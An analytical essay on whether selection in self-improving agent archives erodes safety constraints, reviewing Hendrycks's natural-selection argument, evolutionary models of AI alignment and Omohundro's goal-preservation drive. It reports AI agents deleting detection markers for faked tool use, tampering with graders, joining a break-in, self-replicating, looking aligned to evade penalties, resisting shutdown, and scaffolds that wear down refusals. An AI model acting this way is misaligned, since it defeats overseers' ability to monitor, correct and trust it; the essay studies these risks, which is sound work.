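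Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable by definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and reports that methods for reducing it still leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as a measured drop in reasoning performance, which may be zero. Some newer methods have come closer to zero. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples and reports a favorable balance between safety and reasoning across one family of models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data about AI behavior to a model's early training, which appears to affect general capabilities only marginally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss.

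A bigger problem with using the safety tax as evidence about archives is that Huang and colleagues changed a model's weights, while the variants in the Darwin Gödel Machine share the same frozen models. The tax is therefore the same for every variant, and selection can't act on it. Lin and colleagues extend the idea to scaffolds, arguing that variants with safety modules respond more slowly and reject more requests, and so lose out to variants without them. That's plausible for some benchmarks, but the experiments on model weights don't test it.

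### One percent per generation

Lin and colleagues also argue that losses too small to notice can add up to something serious. If compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation, they calculate, the total reduction after 50 generations is 40%. The arithmetic is right, since $0.99^{50} = 0.605$. The 1% is an illustration and not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumption | Compliance left after 50 generations |
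| --- | --- |
| 0.1% lost per generation | 95% |
| 1% lost per generation | 60% |
| 5% lost per generation | 8% |
| 1% of offspring lose the habit, but 10% of the offspring of variants without it regain it | 91% |

The last row shows how much the calculation relies on the loss going only one way. With that much repair, the share of variants without the habit levels off at about 9% and stays there. If edits were equally likely to raise or lower compliance by one percentage point, the average wouldn't move at all. A single line of descent would typically end up about 7 points from where it started, in either direction. (This assumes that it starts well short of 100%.)

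Fifty generations is also a long lineage for current archives. Losses accumulate along a line of descent, so a variant's total loss depends on how many edits separate it from the starting agent. If each of the forty or so variants in the main Darwin Gödel Machine archive had a parent chosen uniformly at random from the agents already there, the newest would on average be only about four edits from the start. At a 1% loss per edit, it would keep 96% of the starting agent's compliance. The system selects high-scoring agents with few children more often, so its lineages are probably longer, but 50 successive edits would take a much larger run.

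The point about monitoring is stronger. Suppose a parent follows a rule in 90% of test situations and its child in 89.1%. An auditor would need about 18,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After 50 generations with the same 1% relative decline, the rate would be 54%, and about 25 trials each of the latest variant and the original parent would be enough. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing variants across many generations. An archive that keeps its ancestors makes this fairly easy because the original agent can still be tested.

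Lin and colleagues also warn that a safety module could fail completely over ten generations without any single step looking unusual. A constant rate of loss wouldn't produce this. Losing 90% of a constraint in ten generations means losing about 21% of what remains each time, and about 70 trials of parent and child would usually reveal a drop of that size. A collapse that fast would have to come from a more abrupt change. They mention this possibility, citing work in which alignment holds until it reaches a threshold and then fails suddenly.

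### What the position still has to show

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim. (Ruixiao Lin and Shouling Ji worked on both surveys.) They separate evidence that an update is useful from evidence that it is safe and permitted in its new role. Success on one task is a reason to record what worked there, but it doesn't justify turning the method into a general rule. If selection ignores the relevant constraints, it can retain updates that are safe only under the test conditions. They call this a possible mechanism of drift and say they are not claiming that usefulness and safety are necessarily opposed.

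An agent might, for example, learn to empty its working folder before each task. This is harmless in a sandbox that researchers discard afterwards, and may prevent errors, but on someone's own computer it would delete their files. A version that first checked whether the folder was disposable could have scored just as well, so good performance didn't require the unsafe version. The benchmark didn't favor either version, and the one without the check happened to come first.

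I think that's right as far as it goes, but a possible mechanism leaves open how often archives actually lose constraints.

 To conclude that selection on performance usually erodes constraints, its proponents have to establish at least one of two things.

One is that constraints usually lower the scores of the agents under selection. Researchers could test this by removing a single safeguard from a variant, leaving everything else alone and scoring it again, then repeating this with many other safeguards and benchmarks. A small effect is hard to detect on 60 tasks, but as the example of asking showed, it also takes many generations to matter.

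The other is that edits remove constraints faster than anything restores them. Testing this requires counting how many children lose a safeguard that their parent had and how many regain one that their parent lacked. If the safeguard also helps the score, selection will offset some of the loss, so the counts need to be set against that benefit. *SEABench* (2026) reports more safety failures after self-evolution even where task completion improved. This fits the position's prediction, but either cause could produce the increase.

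## The natural-selection argument about AI populations

An archive that loses a constraint, either by accident or because the constraint lowers scores, ends up with careless agents. Some writers expect worse from AI populations in general, arguing that natural selection will favor AIs that spread and persist in ways that harm people, whatever their developers intend. These writers mostly have in mind AIs competing across a whole economy, so it isn't clear how much of the argument applies to a few dozen variants on one laboratory's servers.

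### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known version comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble earlier members and spread at different rates. AIs will meet these conditions.
2. Competition among companies and militaries will weaken safety measures and may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
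3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish traits.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

Here, behavior is "selfish" if it increases the spread of an organism's or agent's own information, often harming others. The term implies nothing about motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this leave more offspring, and they do it without any malice toward the ant. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents that gave short, wrong answers were selfish in the same sense, because they left more copies of their prompts while harming anyone who wanted correct answers.

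The argument defines selfishness broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as acting selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then have less control.

The three conditions for natural selection come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and are easy to meet. Hendrycks calls the second one "retention" because it doesn't require copying. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors if its developers reuse the architecture and the data. Hendrycks also applies the idea to web browsers. Internet Explorer died out and Chrome spread, and even Chrome's rivals now imitate it. But Chrome spread because people liked it. When the conditions hold, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about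 competition and selfishness.

Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with a story. Companies hand decisions to AIs because AIs are cheaper. At first, people check the output carefully, but after months or years without a correction they drop the checks to save money. Companies that keep checking lose business. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed. Other companies then copy it.

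Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he compares IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect, with later systems that learn for themselves and are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish AIs, since a system can be opaque without doing anything to spread itself. Hendrycks also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop natural selection.

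The claim about selfishness depends on which traits would help an AI spread. These include being useful, merely seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. An AI entangled in a company's daily operations is more likely to be around later than one that is easy to deactivate. Animals do evolve to help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people. Trading favors works only while people have something to offer in return, and selection for helping relatives would lead AIs to help other AIs. Very intelligent AIs might reason their way to being moral, but people could rely on this only if moral truths exist, can be discovered, and are good for people, and if the AIs act on them.

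### What happens when people choose which AIs to copy

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the natural-selection argument was purely verbal and lacked the formal models common in evolutionary biology and economics. He asked for a model in which people, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The model would also assume that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie what an agent receives to how well it serves its employer. If AIs stopped doing useful work altogether, people might stop investing in them, and the AIs would then stop spreading.

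Lo and Zhao's model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes something close to the first assumption. Its population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a heritable policy form a lineage, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

In each generation, every instance either spends all its resources on producing more instances (the self-directed action) or spends a fraction $c$ of them on a service to people (the aligned action). The heritable trait is $f$, the share of a lineage's instances that take the aligned action.

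With probability $p$, a generation brings a shock that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a failure of the weights or infrastructure that its instances share. The instances then need restoring. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they direct their help. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, and $a$ is its capacity to do so relative to people's. If people offer no rewards apart from restoration, and $s$ is above one half, selection favors the aligned share

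$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,a}{2s-1}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of helping people as insurance against shocks. The second subtracts for human help that reaches instances which did nothing to earn it, and the third for the lineage's ability to recover alone.

Suppose shocks come in 5% of generations and helping costs 10% of an instance's resources:

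| Accuracy of human help ($s$) | Relative capacity for self-repair ($a$) | Aligned share that selection favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 74% or less | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 100% | 0.53 or more | 0% |

A mixture can end up larger than either extreme because it spreads the risk. In the first row, a fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage survives shocks intact but gives up 10% of its growth in every normal generation. A half-aligned lineage gives up only 5% but loses half its instances in each shock. Since shocks are rare, the half-aligned lineage is typically about five times as large as the fully aligned one after 100 generations.

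Rewards in normal times can do more than restoration. Selection favors full alignment if $(2s-1)B \ge c$, where $s$ is the probability that people judge correctly, $B$ is the reward, and $c$ is the output an instance loses by helping, with $B$ and $c$ measured as fractions of its normal output. If helping reduces output by 10% and people judge correctly 95% of the time, a reward of about 11% is enough. So Cowen was right that human choices can change the result.

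Several things can undo this in the model. AI lineages may invest in repairing themselves, or grow so numerous that each instance gets little human help. People may also stop judging AIs, because the effort falls on those who do it while everyone shares the benefit. The model also assumes that serving people slows an AI's growth unless people compensate for this, which is close to what Hendrycks and Cowen disagree about. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the parameters.

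### Penalties and the time selection takes

Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people reduce the replication of any instance they judge to be self-directed. This part of the model has no shocks or rewards. It adds two types of AI that avoid the penalty without serving anyone. One stays self-directed but pays to look aligned, and the other pays to spread through channels that people don't control. In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of the other instances. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed instance that faces no penalty:

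| Type | Cost | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-directed | none | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Compliant | 10% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Looks aligned | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escapes control | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, self-direction remains more advantageous. A stronger one favors AIs that only look aligned, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake, and those mistakes do more damage when penalties are harsh.

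The upper limit therefore depends a lot on the error rate. If evaluators in the same example misjudged 5% of instances instead of 10%, any penalty above about 11% would favor compliance, with no upper limit. But if looking aligned put agents at less of a disadvantage than being aligned, no penalty would favor compliance at any error rate.

Alignment that depends on such penalties may not outlast them. Suppose control ends, people then help all AIs indiscriminately, and alignment reduces an AI's fitness by 5%. After fifty AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of what it was when control ended.

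Selection is much slower when the types grow at similar rates. Lo and Zhao simulated populations in which people still favored aligned instances after penalties ended, but too weakly to keep alignment as common as before. The median time for the aligned share to come close to its new long-run level was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, depending on the settings, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months per generation. Hendrycks expects much shorter generations, with millions or billions in a human lifetime once AIs copy and edit themselves.

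Archives also have short generations, but only a few of them. The lineages in the main Darwin Gödel Machine run were probably far shorter than 600 edits. Selection can still change agents' habits in far fewer than 600 generations if the advantage is large, as in the earlier example of asking before deleting files.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made the evolutionary case again in *PNAS* in April 2026. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the criteria.

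An example of the second would be agents that copy themselves across the internet and persist wherever they find computing power. This setting best fits Hendrycks's argument, since only spreading and surviving count. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the danger is further off, also writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

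The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of the *PNAS* paper, lists the Darwin Gödel Machine among the systems moving further towards self-improving AI. It is reasonable to argue that this also makes it more like an ecosystem. A cattle breeder looks at the animals and decides which to mate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents write their own edits and a program draws the parents, so people may not look at a variant until the run is over. The full title of *Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the process "open-ended evolution".

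It is still a breeder scenario by the abstract's definition, though. People chose the benchmark and wrote the formula that picks parents, and no variant can reproduce except through that formula, so people still control selection even though it is automated. It is harder to tell whether a system is a breeder scenario when agents can edit the selection rule or act on the open internet. Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds for this reason in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

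Control over breeding has worked well with farm animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that Charles Darwin based the idea of natural selection on the work of animal and plant breeders. But breeding cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't make them better at escaping or at understanding the farmer's plans. In a press release on the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, predicts that people will instead select AI for cognitive capacity, as measured by benchmarks, and that this may erode control and weaken alignment. An agent that is better at finding bugs in other people's software is probably also better at finding bugs in its own sandbox, which would make it harder to control.

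This is an example of correlated selection, and it concerns ability. A more capable agent can get around more restraints, but whether it tries depends on its constraints and on whether getting around a restraint raises its score.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want AI reproduction to stay under absolute and centralized human control, because evolution will exploit any weakness in partial measures. Similarly, antibiotics kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones with less competition.

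Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 variants copy themselves to outside machines, and a check catches and removes 95 of them. The other five use a method the check can't detect. The behavior has dropped from 10% of the population to about 0.6% (5 in 905), but if copying themselves lets these five multiply 20% faster than the rest each generation, and their descendants inherit the method, they will make up half the population after about 29 generations.

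If copying themselves gives these variants no advantage, their share stays at about 0.6%. An imperfect restraint selects for evasion only if the forbidden behavior helps a variant multiply and its descendants can inherit the means of evasion. In an archive, the first condition depends on the score.

People can also make mistakes when they fully control breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, and that behavioral tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

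### The argument inside a closed archive

The first two conditions for natural selection clearly hold in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, since each child is an edited copy of its parent. Variants also differ in how often they reproduce, but their odds depend only on the benchmark score and the number of working children, so most of the traits on Hendrycks's list gain a variant very little:

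- A variant that somehow made extra copies of itself would gain nothing unless the system admitted them to the archive as its children. Even then, each working child would lower its own chance of becoming a parent again.
- A variant gains nothing by making itself hard to delete, since the archive keeps every variant anyway.
- More computing power helps only if the variant can use it to solve more tasks during a test.

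The argument does predict variants that pursue the benchmark score by any available means. The variant that deleted the markers for detecting faked tool use did this. It was selfish by Hendrycks's definition, because it improved its chance of leaving descendants to the researchers' detriment. But deleting the markers gave neither the variant nor its descendants any reason to resist shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere.

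Selection would favor agents that spread or persist if doing so raised their scores. An agent might score higher by starting several copies of itself to work on a task in parallel, or by keeping a process running past its time limit. A benchmark could also reward spreading directly. RepliBench, which The Brighter Side of News mentions, tests abilities such as acquiring resources and writing code that propagates itself. Testing for these abilities is useful, but an archive that selected agents by their RepliBench scores would breed agents that are good at spreading.

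An instruction can persist without affecting an agent's score. Suppose a variant's prompt includes the line "never change this file". Its children may leave the file alone when they edit themselves, so its contents pass down the lineage with little loss. Like a parasite, the line helps to preserve itself. It would equally protect a harmful instruction in that file or a safe one, such as a rule about asking before deleting things.

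Hendrycks's claim about competition applies to the people who run the archive more than to the variants in it. A company in a hurry might skip a slow safety test on new variants, or deploy the top scorer over a more cautious variant that scores slightly lower. Either choice could make the deployed agent less safe, but the company can reverse it.

All of this assumes the archive stays closed. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They think agents that can deceive people could gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation, which would make an ecosystem scenario possible.

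Pursuing a score may be enough to lead agents to act outside a test environment. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation did not involve archive selection, but a variant in an archive that raised its score in a similar way would be more likely to become a parent, and its children would inherit any part of the method that was in its code or prompts.

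## Why constraints might survive without being selected for

The arguments so far mostly suggest that archives will lose their constraints. But a constraint can survive even if the selection score doesn't directly reward it. It may be in a part of the system that the search can't change, or an older variant may still have it. It may also help the agent solve tasks, or the agent that writes the edits may deliberately preserve it.

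### What a frozen model keeps

If a frozen model's training makes it decline to write ransomware, every variant in the archive keeps that training. Most of the constraints people care about in the Darwin Gödel Machine probably come from the model's training, since the starting agent had few others.

Some trained behavior also holds up against contrary instructions. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) tried to plant harmful rules in the instructions of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Neither model followed rules that contradicted basic facts, such as a rule that a week has six days. Of ten candidate rules, only one did enough damage to be useful for the experiment. It told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and it cut Qwen3-4B's arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 10%. A model's refusals are probably easier to override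 than its knowledge of basic facts, since people regularly find prompts that get around refusals.

A scaffold can also weaken refusals without containing any argument against them. The edit that had the agent make several attempts and let a second model call choose among them could do this, though it has nothing to do with safety and doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, the scaffold makes five independent attempts, and the second call always picks a finished program over a refusal. The agent then refuses only 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 = 0.59$. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the agent refuses 95% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the effect would probably be smaller.

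The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model inside it. The best SWE-bench scaffold that Zhang and colleagues found raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about 40. These gains are in ability, but the difference between them is a reason to retest constraints whenever a developer puts a new model into an old scaffold.

### Going back to an ancestor

When an edit removes a constraint, the unedited parent stays in the archive. The search could branch from it again by chance, but this is unlikely if the constraint was lost early. Suppose the first edit in a run removes the instruction to ask before deleting files, and every later agent descends from that first child. The archive holds 40 agents, including the starting agent, which solves 20% of the tasks and has one working child. The others each solve 45% and have one working child, except the newest,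 which has none. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, the starting agent is selected about once in 320 draws. At those odds, the chance of returning to it in another 80 draws is 22%.

Even then, the new branch would start far behind. Rong He calculates that in the main SWE-bench run, a 10-point gap between two parents predicts a 6.5-point gap between their children. A new child of the starting agent would therefore score about 16 points below the other variants' children, and the system would rarely pick it as a parent. A recent loss is easier to reverse, because the variant just before the loss often scores nearly as well as its child.

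A constraint's survival doesn't depend only on chance, because someone who finds the instruction missing can paste it back into the best variant and keep all the later improvements. This is harder if later code relies on the constraint being absent, for example if a new tool deletes files without a step where it could ask and wait for an answer.

But somebody has to think of testing for that particular constraint, because the benchmark score doesn't show the loss and may even have gone up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a model in which one lineage already behaves in the best way for its environment, while another keeps improving toward a wrongly specified target and settles on the wrong behavior. The population still recovers because natural selection acts on real outcomes, so the first lineage eventually outgrows the second, though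 this can take very long if the two behaviors are similar. An archive also keeps its older lineages, but how often they reproduce depends on the same benchmark that rewarded the wrong behavior.

### Constraints that help the score

Some constraints survive because dropping them costs the agent points. A coding agent that runs the tests before it reports success will catch some of its own mistakes. The search can even add care of this kind, as it did with the passage-swapping command. The following are my guesses at how dropping various constraints would affect a SWE-bench score:

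| Constraint | Likely effect of dropping it |
| --- | --- |
| Run the tests before reporting success | Lower score, because faulty patches go through |
| Read a file before overwriting it | Lower score, because the agent destroys code it needs |
| Avoid commands with very large output | Somewhat lower score, because the output crowds out useful text |
| Refuse to write malware | None, because no task asks for it |
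| Keep users' passwords private | None, because the sandbox holds no real users' data |
| Ask before deleting files | None or a higher score, because nobody answers |
| Leave the monitoring of tool use alone | A higher score, if the score depends on what the monitor records |

The constraints in the first three rows protect the agent's own work. The others mostly protect other people, and the agent's benchmark score doesn't drop when it harms them. Such a constraint can still improve the score by accident, but there is no general reason to expect this.

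Selection gives even a helpful habit only limited protection, because the habit's benefit has to outweigh the rate at which edits break it. Rong He finds that, out of 58 tasks, a typical edit in the main run made the agent solve about 7 that its parent had failed and fail about 6 that its parent had solved. If edits change the measured behavior that much, selection will barely favor a habit that adds one solved task in 60.

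Selection also keeps only the part of a habit that raises the agent's score. An agent may keep checking that its patch passes the tests but stop checking whether the patch opens a security hole. Both checks are forms of carefulness, so a developer who sees the agent do the first might wrongly assume it also does the second.

### Would an agent protect its own goals?

Natural mutations have no author, but an AI agent writes the edits in an archive, and it might keep its values on purpose. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

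1. The system chooses actions by their expected effect on its current goal.
2. Editing its own code is one such action, and it affects everything the system does afterwards.
3. A version with a different goal would pursue that goal instead, so it would usually do worse by the current one.
4. The system therefore avoids edits that change its goal.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, which presents the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. To avoid this, the agent would study itself closely and think hard before changing itself. Omohundro allows three cases in which an agent might change its utility function: the function refers to its own stored contents, it takes up so much memory that deleting parts is worthwhile, or visibly adopting a taste for revenge would deter an opponent in a conflict.

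Philosophers dispute how strong this tendency is. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Even if rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, they could still tend to do so. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased toward preserving them but won't necessarily do so.

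I think the bigger problem for archives is that Omohundro's argument is about agents protecting their goals, and many constraints aren't goals. In the same talk, Omohundro imagines giving an AI a revulsion to changing its own code, and expects it to build other agents that make the changes instead. By the same reasoning, an agent whose goal really was a higher benchmark score would protect that goal and treat "ask before deleting" as an obstacle. The argument applies to the constraint only if keeping it is one of the agent's goals. Even then, the agent may have to trade it off against its other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together.

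The Darwin Gödel Machine also gives its models little opportunity for such deliberation. The parent agent implements o1's proposal without seeing the failure that led to it. The task is to improve coding ability, so either model would have to bring up the agent's constraints unprompted.

A more modest version of the argument could still apply. The same frozen model implements every edit, so if its training makes it less likely to remove safeguards, that tendency carries over to each generation. But one variant deleted the tool-use markers against its instructions, which suggests that the tendency isn't reliable.

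### How directed the edits are

If agents chose their edits carefully, the edits should at least fix the failures that prompted them. Rong He tested this on the public logs of six Darwin Gödel Machine runs, using an idea from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's 1943 experiment on whether bacterial mutations respond to the virus that selects them. The system usually picks one of the parent's failures at random and shows it to the model that proposes the edit. If that failure shapes the edit, the child should fix it more often than it fixes the parent's other failures.

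Across 145 edits, the children fixed the failure shown 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. This difference could be due to chance, but if the true rate for the failure shown had been 8 percentage points higher than for the others, the test would have had an 89% probability of detecting it. The logs may still have been useful, because the system asks for general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every task wouldn't fix the failure shown more often than the others. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

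Rong He also simulated the main run with edits whose average effect was zero. Selection among them raised the best score to 51% in the median simulation, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among undirected edits is therefore enough to explain the rise, though other explanations remain possible.

Adaptation is much faster in Lo and Zhao's model, which assumes that each attempt at self-improvement moves the agent a random distance toward its target. In one example, cutting the losses from outdated behavior to 1% of their initial level takes about 145 generations by natural selection alone, but only about six when agents also learn, pass on what they learn and make one such attempt per generation. An agent that searched this efficiently for a higher score would also quickly discard constraints that lowered that score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits seem much less directed, so such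 constraints should last longer.

Directed edits can also be gentler on everything else. In a separate experiment, Rong He had Qwen3-4B revise its own written instructions. When the model saw a question it had failed, together with the correct answer, its revision of the original instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time. Some versions of the instructions also contained three planted rules, one of which the model ignored, so it had no effect on the score. That makes it a reasonable stand-in for a line that selection doesn't reward:

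- When the model saw a specific failure, it removed this rule in 1 of 28 revisions.
- When it learned only which category of question was weak, or saw no evidence at all, it removed the rule in 7 of 10.

When given a specific failure to explain, the model mostly edited the rule it identified as the likely cause and left the rest alone. At a loss rate of 1 in 28 per edit, a line has about a 70% chance of surviving ten edits. The sample is small, and the true loss rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 18%.

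The original instructions contained no bad rule, and the model usually rewrote them completely. A line that limited the length of its reasoning and set the answer format survived word for word in only 9 of 27 revisions, although the model was instructed to keep the format rules. Accuracy fell by 19 points on average. An agent with Omohundro's tendency would be unlikely to lose a line that its own score depended on so often. Qwen3-4B is a very small model, though, and larger ones may keep such lines more reliably. In a follow-up study, Rong He put the line where the model couldn't edit it, and the average losses shrank to one point or less, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

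Agents may also get better at producing working descendants even when that isn't their goal. In the main SWE-bench run, the share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. When the starting agent edited all its descendants instead, the share fell from 42% to 23%. Rong He compares the rise in the main run to the evolution of organisms that tolerate mutations well. If fewer edits break things by accident, fewer should break constraints, but nobody has measured whether they do.

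### Faithful copies of bad values

An agent that deliberately passes on its values would preserve whatever values it already has, including bad ones. Omohundro's main example is a robot that only wants to play chess. To protect that goal, it resists being turned off, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. In an archive, the starting agent might have a habit of reporting success when its tests have failed. An agent that took care to preserve its dispositions would pass this habit on as reliably as a habit of asking before it deletes files, and might reverse a developer's attempt to correct the habit.

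Bad rules can also persist without any such intention. Another rule that Rong He planted told Qwen3-4B to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the test expected "5" and got no credit. None of the 12 revisions the model made after such failures fixed the problem. In six of its diagnoses, the model wrongly said it had not followed the rule, and two of the revisions stated the rule more firmly. In a further test, where the request explicitly allowed the model to change or remove the rule, only 1 of 11 revisions fixed the problem.

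## The case that a laboratory can select for the values it wants

People choose the benchmark and write the rule that picks parents. If a developer finds that the agents in an archive have stopped asking before they delete files, the developer can change the benchmark or the rule to favor agents that ask, rather than wait for a lucky edit to restore the habit. Dog breeders have long selected for behavior in a similar way, and most dogs are much tamer than wolves.

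### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this comparison to answer Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs under human control do too. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient. Meeting the conditions therefore can't show that AIs will become selfish. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's minimal definition but draws a conclusion that follows only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent being decides which individuals reproduce.

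They borrow a framework from another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, it gives a mixed picture:

| Respect | Most Darwinian case | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inheritance | From parents only | From one parent only |
| Size of changes | Small | One edit at a time, occasionally a whole new tool |
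| Source of changes | Undirected | A model proposes them, but they rarely fix the failure it saw |
| Cause of success | The individual's own traits | The variant's own ability, plus luck on a small test |
| Choice of parents | Nobody chooses | A formula that people wrote |

The archive is closer to nature than the AI industry is in most of these respects, since companies copy each other's ideas and often redesign products from scratch. The big difference is in the last row. Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important respect, and they think it matters more in selecting which variants survive than in producing the changes. On their view, haphazard edits would not make the archive wild as long as people control which variants reproduce.

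That is also their test for whether a population is domesticated. House cats pass only partly, because most choose their own mates. AI models have so far passed easily. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not produce it by copying itself and outcompeting other models.

Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI. The outcome depends on what the breeder wants. For an archive, it also depends on whether the laboratory includes what it wants in its selection criteria. A laboratory that selects agents only for solving GitHub issues hasn't selected for docility, even if it has complete control over selection.

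Boudry and Friederich concede that if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", and given some source of variation, natural selection would take over. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. They also consider that advanced AIs might leave human control but plan their own evolution, and they see no reason to expect that selection to be any blinder than breeding by people. This is probably right, but an AI that chooses its successors with foresight might still choose traits that the developer would have rejected.

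### Putting a constraint into the score

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that safety could be part of the evaluation criteria. In the six-variant archive from the first section, only variants 0 and 2 ask before deleting files, and together they get 20% of the draws. Suppose asking counts for a fifth of the selection score and task performance for the rest. An agent that always asks gets the full fifth, and one that never asks gets none of it.

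| Variant | Asks first | Task score | New selection score | Old chance of being drawn | New chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | 20% | 36% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | No | 50% | 40% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 52% | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | No | 30% | 24% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | No | 40% | 32% | 19% | 11% |
| 5 | No | 55% | 44% | 44% | 28% |

The two variants that ask now get 49% of the draws. But if asking lowers an agent's benchmark score by 10 points, it raises the agent's selection score only when asking counts for more than about 9% of that score (at 9%, the agent gains 0.09 and loses 0.91 × 0.10). Below 9%, selection still works against asking, but more slowly than before.

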